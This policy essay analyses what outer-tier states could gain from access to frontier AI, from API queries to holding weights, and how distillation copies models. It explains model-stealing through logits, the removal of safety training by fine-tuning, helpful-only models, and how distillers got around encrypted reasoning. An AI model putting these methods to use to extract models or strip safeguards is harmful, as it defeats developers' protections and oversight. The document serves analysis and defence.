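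In the model, higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach. In the same example, the penalty for losing the race is 4 per round. When Stafford and Trager reduce this to 1, the leader refuses to share at any gap because it no longer fears a race enough.

The deal can still work with some secrecy. For some parameter values, the follower gains nothing by researching in secret, so the leader can share technology without being able to check whether the follower is doing so. If the follower can't see what the leader has discovered, the leader can hand over technology on a fixed schedule. However, an unlucky leader may have nothing new to hand over when the date arrives, and the follower can't tell bad luck from cheating.

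Stafford and Trager also test a version in which the leader pays the follower money instead of sharing technology. The follower then falls further behind, until the leader no longer fears it and stops paying. Because the follower foresees this, it plans to start racing before that point, and because the leader foresees that too, the deal can fail from the start. Sharing technology avoids this problem by preserving the follower's ability to race, although in some cases only money works.

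The paper mentions API access only in a footnote, as another way to compensate a follower. By the paper's logic, API access seems closer to money than to shared knowledge, because a state can use a model for years without learning how to build one. Unless the state learns a lot from the model's answers, its threat to race weakens as the leader advances. A self-enforcing deal would therefore have to include some of the methods and know-how that most tiered designs reserve for the core.

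The result is even worse for states that could never race. In the model, the leader has no reason to share anything with a follower that would drop out anyway. Most of the 150 or so countries that might form an outer tier are probably in this position. They would need some other source of influence, or a generous core.

Sharing has its own risks. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that when rivalry is moderate or the follower is not very capable, the follower uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Sharing that closed the gap could therefore cause the danger it was meant to prevent. The deal in *The IAEA Solution* partly addresses this risk by keeping the gap constant.

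Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical example. Many states without nuclear weapons objected to the first US-Soviet draft, and the superpowers then added guarantees of civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons but only nine have them, though Stafford and Trager accept that American and Soviet security guarantees also helped limit the number. The evidence on the effect of sharing civilian technology is mixed. Some studies find that states receiving civilian nuclear assistance became more likely to pursue weapons, though one of them also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

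For AI, the model gives the conditions for a deal but not how likely they are to hold. Nobody knows how many discoveries separate the United States from China, or how either government would weigh losing against spending another year on research. Stafford and Trager do not specify how to measure a unit of research. The model also has only two players, so it cannot show whether 30 followers would stay united or whether the leader could buy them off one at a time.

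### Income, votes and possession

What a state would accept in place of development rights depends on why it wants AI. Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind calls for benefit sharing: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and geopolitical aims such as gaining partners to support safety rules or oppose a rival. They also divide the possible benefits into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money.

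Money could do a lot for growth, but it does little for self-determination if a state can only spend it on someone else's models. Dependence gives the supplier leverage, and Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the five main challenges of benefit sharing. They note that the same effect may look bad to people who value self-determination and good to people with certain geopolitical goals. Another challenge is that benefit sharing may be redundant. Leading chatbots were already available in most countries by early 2025, so a promise of access is worth only as much as it adds to what a state could already buy.

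*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that firms pledge to share any windfall profits. A firm that signs early gives up little, because it will probably never earn enough to owe anything.

Payments under such a commitment can rise in steps, like income tax. Suppose, with invented rates, that a firm owes nothing on profits up to 1% of world output, 10% of any profits between 1% and 5%, and 30% of anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion and the firm earned $6 trillion, it would owe

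0 + 10% × $4 trillion + 30% × $1 trillion = $700 billion,

or about 12% of its profits. A firm earning $500 billion would owe nothing. The steps mean that the commitment doesn't hamper firms that are merely successful, but they also mean that recipients get nothing for a long time, perhaps forever.

Hart and Moore separate the right to an asset's profits from the right to decide how to use it, and argue that a company can get a share of profits by contract and needs ownership only for control. Hart adds that income without control may be insecure. A manager who has promised an investor a share of the profits can pay herself a large salary or reinvest the earnings, leaving little to distribute. An investor with voting rights could stop her. A 10% equity reserve for countries in good standing, as in "Intelsat for AGI", would have this weakness if it carried no votes.

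A large enough vote could protect a state's dividends but would not keep a model running after a cut-off. A copy of the weights would keep the model running but would not protect the dividends. A state should prefer the copy if it is worried about hospitals going offline, and the votes if it is worried about what the core will build next.

Contracts can also transfer control when things go wrong. Hart cites research by Kaplan and Strömberg which found that investors in start-ups often gain voting or board control if earnings or net worth fall below a set level. A joint project could give outer-tier states more votes whenever the core missed a payment or suspended access. Start-up investors can ask a court to enforce such terms, but outer-tier states would need the core to accept its loss of voting power.

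### Promises to pay after AGI

Hart gives an example of a promise that fails because it would be kept only at the end of a project. A manager owes an investor $80 but has only $40. The project will earn $100 in its last year, or the investor can seize its assets now and sell them for $60. Both would gain if the project continued and the manager paid the investor out of the $100. But the assets will be worthless after the last year, so the manager could keep everything and the investor would have nothing to seize. The investor therefore sells now, which yields $40 less than continuing the project would have.

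The core could end up in the manager's position, because after AGI it might no longer need other states to stay out of the race, supply chips or respect export controls. In *The IAEA Solution*, the leader keeps its final discovery to itself and the follower has no further moves, so nothing in the model would enforce a later payment.

One reply is for the core to pay an outer-tier state in advance, before the state's bargaining power disappears. Hart notes that an upfront payment can compensate the weaker side for later hold-up, provided the contract can specify what that side must do in return. But the core would then have to trust the state, which Stafford and Trager point out could take a lump sum and continue to race. Instalments tied to inspections would limit that risk, but some of the money would still be unpaid when AGI arrives. The core might also have little to pay in advance, because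 the large profits would come later and it would still be paying for training.

The core could also place valuable assets where the outer tier can seize them. Hart explains that collateral protects a lender because the borrower cannot bargain the debt below what the assets would sell for. The foreign data centres that Bostrom suggests would serve as collateral because host governments could seize them if the United States broke its commitments.

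Data centres are rather poor collateral for a long-term promise. In Hart's theory, assets must keep their value to secure a long-term debt, and AI chips become outdated within a few years. A seized data centre might also contain only encrypted weights, with no engineers willing to run them. Financial reserves held in the recipient's own country would keep their value better, but holding them there is close to paying in advance. Neither kind of collateral helps countries that do not host any.

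Bostrom also wants the American government to promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell. Such promises would make these measures politically harder to take. They would be easier to believe if American investors held the same shares and would be hurt by the same measures, although a government could still single out foreigners.

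Mutual dependence may be the most promising reply, because it gives the core its own reason to keep supplying. In the earlier example, the supplier lost nothing from a cut-off and could demand an extra 125. If a cut-off also cost the supplier 100, perhaps because the other state stopped selling it chipmaking machines, an equal split of the gains from agreement would reduce the payment to 75. The state would keep 25, slightly more than the 20 from its own programme. A fallback that reduced the state's own loss from 150 to 50 would have the same effect.

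The chip-supplying countries have this kind of leverage today, but it might not last, since AGI could help the core replace them as suppliers. Chip factories take time to build even with excellent designs, so the leverage might continue for some years after AGI. A country that supplies nothing the core needs would have to secure its benefits before then, or join a group that includes one of the chip suppliers.

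## Levels of model access, from queries to joining a training run

A supplier can grant access to a model at several levels, from answering questions to letting outsiders help with training, but economic theory mostly treats access as something a state either has or lacks. The published designs for a joint AGI project mostly offer API access or a licensed copy of the weights, with little detail on other levels.

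### How researchers came to grade access

Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) appeared when AI developers were mainly debating which results to publish. Shevlane pointed out that a model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which they can use without copying. Under structured access, "use controls" limit who may use the model and for what, while "modification and reproduction controls" stop users from escaping those limits by altering or rebuilding it.

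Publishing only part of a system is a poor substitute. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot without the final piece of code that produced its text. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but users could find a replacement online and have the complete system.

Later work divided access more finely. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) described six steps: fully closed, released in stages, hosted on the developer's own site, available through an API, downloadable as weights, and fully open. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) listed the kinds of access outside researchers need: sampling (sending prompts and reading the output), fine-tuning, inspecting a model's internals, modifying them, and obtaining background material such as training data.

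*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors miss too much with black-box access, which only lets them send queries. White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights, and grey-box access lies between the two.

The newest frameworks set levels of access for outside evaluators, who test models for dangers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels, each combining a depth of access with an amount of information about the model. It matches them to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) for RUSI, a British defence think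 tank, with support from Google, which would have to grant such access. It compares six types of access with seven security risks, such as model theft and stolen login details.

The terms for levels of access are not settled. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning as grey-box access, but Casper and colleagues exclude it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for a company that can read the logs of a model it deploys but not the model's internals. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, on an event held in May 2026, reports that the field still has no shared working definition of access. A treaty that promised "grey-box access" would therefore guarantee very little, and an outer-tier state should ask for a list of permitted operations instead.

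Evaluators need a model for days or weeks, but a state would want to rely on it for years. Suppose a health ministry wants to adapt a frontier model for nurses in rural clinics, who speak a national language with little text online. The table shows what the ministry would keep at each level of access if the supplier cut it off.

| Level of access | What the ministry has after a cut-off |
|---|---|
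| Filtered queries | Its prompts and saved answers |
| Queries with fewer safeguards | The same, and a better idea of what the model can do |
| Token probabilities | Also its measurements of the model's reliability |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Its training examples, but not the adapted model |
| Reading internal activations | Its findings about how the model works |
| A copy of the weights | The adapted model |
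| Checkpoints and training data | Earlier versions of the model, and much of the recipe |
| A seat in the training team | People who know how to make a successor, though perhaps no copy of the model |

Once a recipient holds a model's weights, the supplier can no longer cut off access to that version. But the recipient learns how to make the next version only by taking part in training.

### Sending queries

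With ordinary API access, the ministry can put a glossary and some worked examples at the start of each request, and the model will tend to follow them. Shevlane shows how a company could use this technique to turn GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, into a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions.

The supplier can read the questions and answers, limit or end the service, and prohibit an entire category of use. In one of Shevlane's examples, a developer vets its customers and turns away anyone who wants medical diagnoses. A rule like that could exclude our ministry.

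Answers alone reveal little about how the model works, though a determined user could train another model on them (distillation). The nurses may send more sensitive information than they receive, because their questions describe patients.

The ministry could also lose a model it has spent a year testing if the supplier replaces it with a newer one. Bucknall and Trager recommend that suppliers keep old versions available to researchers. A ministry would need its contract to guarantee the same access.

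Some suppliers let trusted users query a model with fewer safeguards. The supplier can switch off the filters that screen questions and answers, or provide a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. If the model gives no useful answer about an opioid overdose, the ministry can use this access to find out whether the model lacks the knowledge or a safeguard blocked the answer.

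The supplier still runs the server and can restore the filters at any time. The risk at this level is that the model will give dangerous help. Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious user could use a helpful-only model for cyberattacks. A supplier might trust a health ministry with such a model but worry about giving it to the same government's intelligence service.

Even a state with this access might not get the best model. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post, warns of a growing gap between the models a laboratory's employees can use and those outsiders can use. An outer-tier state could have generous access to a model that the core's own staff no longer use.

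Token probabilities give the ministry a more precise view. A language model assigns a score, or logit, to every token that might come next. If token *i* has the score *z*<sub>*i*</sub>, its probability is

*p*<sub>*i*</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>*i*</sub> / *T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z*<sub>*j*</sub> / *T*),

where the "temperature" *T* sets how random the output is. An ordinary user sees only the token that the system picks.

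Suppose the model picks the wrong unit 2% of the time when asked in the national language about a dose. A ministry that sees only the answers has to estimate this rate by repeating the question, and after *n* repetitions its estimate has a standard error of √(0.02 × 0.98 / *n*). A standard error of half a percentage point takes 784 repetitions. If the unit is a single token and the ministry can also see the token probabilities, it can read the 2% directly from one query.

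The supplier can withdraw the probabilities and leave the rest of the service running, and it may want to because they reveal part of the model's design. A model calculates the scores for its whole vocabulary, perhaps 100,000 tokens, from a much shorter list of *d* internal numbers, so the scores can vary in only about *d* independent ways. A user who collects enough of them can work out *d*, which gives a clue to the model's size but doesn't let the user run the model.

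### Changing and inspecting a model on the supplier's servers

Fine-tuning through an API lets the ministry change the model without receiving a copy of it. The ministry might upload 20,000 clinic conversations in the national language, and the supplier's servers would adjust a copy of the model to fit them. Including that many examples in every request would be slow and expensive.

The supplier now holds both the conversations and the adapted model, and can switch the model off. The ministry still has its own copy of the conversations, which it could use to adapt an open-weight model if the supplier cut off access. At this level, the data may therefore be the most lasting thing the ministry gains from the project.

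The ministry may learn less about fine-tuning than it expects, because an API may hide the settings, which Casper and colleagues note can take developers weeks or months to choose. Suppliers also have good reason to check what customers upload, because studies that Casper and colleagues cite found that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples could almost entirely undo a model's safety training.

Activations are the numbers a model calculates as it processes an input. Reading them can help with problems that are hard to rule out from answers alone. For example, the ministry might worry that the model gives worse advice when a patient's name suggests an ethnic minority. It could train a simple classifier to guess the patient's ethnicity from the activations. If good classifiers kept failing, the model would probably have little basis for treating the groups differently. If one succeeded, the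 model might still treat them equally, so the ministry would need further tests.

The supplier can allow this without handing over the weights. With what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, outsiders can run any analysis they like on the model but can't copy its weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) also uses this level of access. Outsiders could develop their tests on a mock model and send them to the supplier to run on the real one, or they could work in a secure room at the developer's offices. In either case the supplier can see what the ministry is looking for and end the arrangement.

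Some results that look harmless could reveal the model's weights. Casper and colleagues warn that the products of weights and activations may let someone reconstruct the weights, whereas sharing a small subset of the weights themselves is unlikely to pose much risk. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the effect of each form of access on theft and duplication as an open research question. The ministry and its supplier would therefore have little agreed science to settle a dispute over a particular request.

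It is also unclear how much the ministry would learn. The researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed thought mature methods for interpreting a model's internals would be valuable, but disagreed about how attainable they were. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box testing, because it shows how the system behaves in practice.

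However, queries are unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only certain inputs trigger. A state that suspects a foreign supplier of planting one has a strong reason to want deeper access. That would be more than most outside evaluators get, since they currently tend to work with black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

### Holding the weights

With a copy of the weights, the ministry can run the model in its own data centre, keep patients' questions in the country, and fine-tune it without the supplier's permission. The supplier no longer sees how the ministry uses the model and can't switch it off.

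This decision is very hard for the supplier to reverse, and Shevlane notes that recipients can easily pass on what they receive. Solaiman considers restrictions on who may download a model unreliable for the same reason. The weights of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, leaked 12 days after the company first offered it as a hosted service. Inspectors might catch a ministry that broke its licence, but they could not be sure of recovering every copy.

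The ministry still needs hardware to run the model. If the model has a trillion parameters and each takes one byte, the weights fill 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs at least 13 chips, plus extra memory to handle requests. A government that wanted to hurt the ministry could block the sale of replacement chips and wait for the old ones to fail.

### Guarded weights inside the user's country

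A compromise is to place encrypted weights on servers in the ministry's country, inside hardware designed to keep out even the people who operate it. The main method is confidential computing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that the processor has built-in keys, encrypts data as it leaves the chip, and isolates the model from other software on the machine in a protected "enclave". Through a process called attestation, a remote user can check that the enclave runs the expected code on genuine hardware. The supplier could make this check before releasing the key to the weights, and the ministry could make it before sending patients' data.

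Whether this protects the ministry from a cut-off depends on who controls the key. If the enclave needs the supplier's approval every day, the ministry has something close to API access, with better privacy and shorter delays. If it never needs approval again, the ministry can run that version for as long as the hardware lasts, although it can't freely inspect or alter it. A treaty could set a period in between. If each approval lasted 12 months and the supplier renewed it every month, the ministry would always have at least 11 months to move to its fallback.

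A similar lock could be built into the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes chips that would slow down or stop without a regularly renewed certificate from another party. This would be worse for the ministry than a lock on one model, because withholding the certificate could also disable any open-weight model the ministry ran on the same chips.

Nvidia has sold AI chips with confidential computing since the generation that includes the H100. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reports that customers can use it without changing their programs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tested a newer generation and found that changes to software and configuration removed most of the slowdown it causes. Protecting a model during training is harder than protecting it in use.

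The security of the weights is less certain than the speed. The benchmarking paper states that the weights stay encrypted in the chip's memory. *CloakLM* (2026) states that Nvidia's hardware restricts who can read this memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted, because encrypting them would slow every calculation too much. The two papers contradict each other, since both cover the Blackwell generation. *CloakLM* at least gives an engineering reason for its account, and a cautious supplier would assume it is right.

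A host government is also more dangerous than a dishonest cloud technician, because it owns the building and could spend years taking the machines apart in a laboratory. Guarded hosting therefore looks usable today between governments that largely trust each other, but it looks too immature to protect a frontier model from a determined host.

### Learning to make the next model

Checkpoints are copies of the weights that developers save during training. The ministry could take one saved before the supplier added its own style and refusals, and continue training it on national-language text. With access to the training data, the ministry could check how much text in the language the model had learned from, and whether most of it was poor machine translation.

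Suppliers can give others access to training data and checkpoints without handing over copies. Charnock and colleagues include controlled searches of the training data in their fullest level of disclosure, and classify queries to a checkpoint as black-box access. A contract need not grant the levels of access in order. For example, a state might be allowed to query an early checkpoint but never hold the finished weights.

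If the supplier hands over the files, it loses control of them and reveals much of how the model was made. Solaiman lists training code, configuration settings and measurements from the training run among the components that help others replicate a model. Competitors could also copy the developer's methods for choosing data.

Even with all these files, the ministry's engineers might struggle to train a successor. Some of the necessary knowledge is tacit: people acquire it through practice and may never write it down. An experienced engineer might recognise from the shape of a graph that a run is going wrong, and know which change to try. The weights result from many such judgements, but they don't record the reasons behind them or the failed attempts.

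Engineers on the training team could learn these things and also influence early choices that are hard to change later, such as how to divide text into tokens. If the developers ignore the national language, a sentence in it might take three times as many tokens as the same sentence in English, which would make answers in that language roughly three times as expensive.

The evidence on tacit knowledge in AI is indirect. Casper and colleagues observe that developers regularly try to recruit each other's researchers, and suggest that employees may therefore spread more tacit knowledge than auditors do. Charnock and colleagues worry that evaluators who work for several companies could spread tacit knowledge by accident. Both points suggest that the knowledge is valuable, but they don't show how many months or years it would save a new team.

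The core can remove a foreign engineer from the team but can't erase what the engineer has learned, so it may restrict who joins. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that many secure government facilities require staff to be citizens, or even to have been born in the country. It also describes the F-35 fighter programme, whose three tiers of partners receive different amounts of technology.

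In the Manhattan Project, Britain and Canada contributed research and some scientists, but the United States kept them out of decisions and denied them access to the bomb after the war. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. Its scientists had brought knowledge home, but Britain had also done important research before joining, so the case can't show how much working on the project helped.

A seat could also be nearly worthless. An engineer who only translated test questions would learn little about training, so a state would have to negotiate which jobs its people held. Its people would also need a large cluster to work on when they came home, and their knowledge would go out of date as the core changed its methods.

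## Experiments on copying a model through its outputs

A ministry with API access doesn't receive the model's weights, but it can train another model on the many answers it receives. This is called distillation, and the model that supplies the answers is the teacher, while the one trained on them is the student. Companies routinely distil their own models. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, gives the example of Google, which distils its large Gemini models into the faster and cheaper Flash series. Developers object when a customer uses distillation to build a competitor.

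An outer-tier state could keep its student model after losing access to outputs. If student models are good enough, output access could give the state some of what the designs reserve for holders of development rights.

### From probabilities to text

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) starts from the fact that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers contain information. For example, a model that reads handwritten digits might give one 2 a small probability of being a 3 and another 2 a small probability of being a 7, which shows what each one resembles. A student model trained only on the correct labels doesn't get this information.

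A good teacher model gives one answer nearly all the probability, so the other probabilities are almost zero and barely affect the student. Hinton and colleagues therefore raise the temperature *T*, the setting that controls how evenly a model spreads its probabilities. For example, a teacher's scores might be 8 for "2", 4 for "3" and 0 for "7".

| Temperature | "2" | "3" | "7" |
|---|---|---|---|
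| *T* = 1 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| *T* = 4 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

The student learns to match these softened probabilities, or soft targets, and also learns from the correct answers where someone has supplied them. Training reduces the quantity

loss = (1 − *λ*) *T*² × (−Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log *q*<sub>*i*</sub>) + *λ* × (−log *q*<sub>*c*</sub>).

Here *p*<sub>*i*</sub> and *q*<sub>*i*</sub> are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature *T*, and *q*<sub>*c*</sub> is the student's probability for the correct answer at temperature 1. The weight *λ* is usually small, because Hinton and colleagues got their best results by relying mostly on the teacher. Raising the temperature weakens the effect of the soft targets by a factor of about *T*², so the formula multiplies by *T*² to restore it.

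In their first experiment, a large network trained on 60,000 images of digits made 67 errors on the test. A smaller network made 146 errors when it learned from labels alone, but only 74 when it also learned from the large network's soft targets, which closed about 91% of the gap. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected a setting that made it answer "3" too rarely, the smaller network recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

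An API that returns only text hides these probabilities, so the student learns to predict the teacher's text one token at a time. If *y*<sub>*t*</sub> is the token in position *t*, the loss is

−Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log *q*(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | the prompt and all earlier tokens).

Training a student on text sampled from the teacher is close to the original method of training on the teacher's probabilities. If the API picks each token with the teacher's own probability *p*, and the student gives that token probability *q*, then the average of −log *q* over many picks approaches −Σ *p* log *q*, the soft-target loss at a temperature of 1. Text gives a noisier estimate of this loss, but a customer can compensate by collecting more text. Text can also include the teacher's working, which helps the student learn how to reach an answer.

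### What students have learned from text

In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford released Alpaca, which they made by training Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. The examples cost less than $500, and the training cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, five of the researchers preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's answer 89 times.

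Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, found that such comparisons were misleading. They trained student models on ChatGPT's answers, and human raters judged about 70% of the best students' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the students hardly improved on tests of knowledge, coding and reasoning. They copied ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but often got the facts wrong. Using a larger base model helped much more than adding more of ChatGPT's answers.

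Imitation worked better when it targeted a specific task. On a test of factual questions, a 13-billion-parameter model scored 20% before imitation, 15% after training on general ChatGPT conversations, and 27% after training on ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions. ChatGPT scored 31%.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on reasoning models, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained six smaller models on about 800,000 samples, roughly 600,000 of which contained worked reasoning from DeepSeek's own large models. The table shows scores on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult problems from an American school mathematics competition.

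| Model | How it learned to reason | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | Mainly trial and error, with some worked examples | 79.8% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | From the 800,000 samples | 72.6% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | By trial and error, without the samples | 47.0% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | From the 800,000 samples | 55.5% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | From the 800,000 samples | 28.9% |

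The two 32-billion-parameter rows make the most useful comparison. The model with a teacher did far better than the one that had to discover the methods itself. However, Alibaba had already put all the Qwen models through expensive general training, so the experiment shows what a teacher adds to a good base model, not that a country could get a capable model from 800,000 answers alone.

A student can need far fewer samples. In *s1: Simple Test-Time Scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions with reasoning from a Google model and selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well written. Training on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips and raised a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 27% to 50%. Training on a random 1,000 gave 37%. Training on all 59,000 gave 53%, which is only about one more problem correct than with the selected 1,000.

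The best model isn't always the best teacher either. For *OpenThoughts* (2025), Guha, Marten and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose reasoning data. Student models trained on outputs from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, did better than those trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, although DeepSeek-R1 itself scored higher on the tests than QwQ-32B. A state that wants a model with ordinary reasoning skills may therefore not need the core's model as a teacher.

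Students also learn agent skills, such as searching for information or repairing software, from records of a teacher's actions and their results. In *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (2025), Kang and colleagues found that small students trained on such records performed about as well as students one size larger trained only on written reasoning. In *SWE-smith* (2025), Yang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 successful software repairs by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The student fixed 40% of the bugs in a standard test, while Anthropic had reported 62% for the teacher.

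These results conflict less with those of Gudibande and colleagues than they first appear to, because the later student models had stronger base models and worked in areas where a computer can check the answer, so researchers could discard the teacher's mistakes. The health ministry from the previous section would find distillation harder. Its nurses need broad medical knowledge in a language with little text online, and no program can reliably check the model's advice.

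### What the scores reveal about a model's structure

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that a user who collects enough token scores can work out *d*, the number of internal values from which the model computes those scores. They put the scores for each prompt in one row of a large table and calculated how many rows were independent.

The researchers found *d* to be 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage, two older OpenAI models. They also recovered each model's last layer, up to an unknown change of coordinates, for less than $20. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers warned them.

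The last layer is a small part of a large model. In a trillion-parameter model with 8,000 internal values and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would have 800 million parameters, or 0.08% of the total. Distillation is the more serious leak because it produces a working model.

### What a national quota would allow

If each of DeepSeek's 800,000 samples had 5,000 tokens, the whole set would have

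800,000 × 5,000 = 4 billion tokens.

At $20 per million tokens, a customer would pay about $80,000 for 4 billion tokens. If a joint project gave a country enough access for a million people to use 10,000 tokens a day each, they would use 10 billion tokens a day and reach 4 billion in 9.6 hours. A quota large enough to be useful to a country therefore does not by itself prevent distillation.

Everyday conversations are worse training data than carefully chosen problems. But a state could set aside 1% of its quota for such problems and collect its 4 billion tokens in 40 days.

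The limits on training that some designs impose wouldn't catch this either. A common estimate of the computation in a training run is six operations per parameter per token. For a 32-billion-parameter student and 4 billion tokens, that is

6 × (32 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (4 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 7.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP.

Forethought's draft treaty would let non-members in good standing use up to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP without permission, more than a million times as much. Even MAGIC's stricter threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is over a thousand times higher. Training the base model takes far more computation, but a state can download one that someone else has trained.

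### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee in a memo that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models by distilling them. OpenAI also described new methods of disguising distillation (Bloomberg, in Taipei Times, 2026). Google reported a distillation attempt involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

Anthropic made the most detailed accusation on 23 February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mostly targeted Claude's abilities in coding, reasoning and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model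 within 24 hours.

On 23 April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios published a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He promised to share intelligence with companies and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he conceded the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals.

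A day earlier, a House committee had voted 43–0 for a bill to identify foreign companies that distil American models without permission. Officials would then vote on adding these companies to the Entity List, which restricts their purchases of American technology, and the president could impose sanctions (IAPS, *AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026). By mid-October, the government had put no company on the list over distillation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the bill in mid-November (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026).

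In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further than the White House. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies, the three Anthropic had named plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development and think the Chinese government probably knows about it. They also accuse Moonshot AI of using data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

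China rejected the accusations and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The article adds that the American company Thinking Machines reportedly used other models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data. It also includes the objection that American developers themselves trained on pirated books and other people's articles. DeepSeek had already answered OpenAI in the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. It denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that its web data contained some text written by OpenAI's models.

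Outsiders can confirm only part of this. Toner, who leads a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, finds the evidence of distillation strong, but she relies largely on reports from the developers, who have not released the account records that would let others check who was responsible. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it campaigns for restrictions on chip exports to China and cites distillation as a reason for them.

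The agencies list GPT-5 among the models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. This discrepancy is a reason to want the underlying evidence, though it doesn't make the accusation false.

The benefit to the Chinese companies is even less certain. The agencies infer from the scale of distillation that it is central to these companies' work, but scale is weak evidence of effect. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up, citing their own innovations and other ways of acquiring secrets. Her view seems better supported. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek amount to less than a fifth of the samples DeepSeek used to train its own small student models. The 13 million attributed to MiniMax could have mattered more, but nobody has published a comparison with a model trained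 without them.

### What the defences cost honest users

*Hidden reasoning.* Worked reasoning is valuable for training a student model, so some developers don't show it in full. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning, and API customers send the encrypted blocks back with their next message. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a further check, added because distillers had found ways around the encryption. Newer Claude models reject a request if the customer has changed the conversation that came before the reasoning. The check applies to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, and to every API account on two models.

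Honest developers also edit conversations, for example to shorten a long one. They now have to adapt their software or let the API discard the reasoning, which can greatly increase the number of tokens they pay for. Hiding the reasoning would deprive a health ministry of something more important, the ability to read why the model had recommended a drug. It would also leave the final answers available to a student model, and a state can get worked reasoning from open-weight models.

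Signs of distillation include round-the-clock use, coordinated accounts, and single subscriptions with as much traffic as a large company, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Anthropic also looks for large numbers of similar prompts about a narrow subject. A national health service that sends every nurse's question through one gateway, with the same instructions attached, would show many of these signs.

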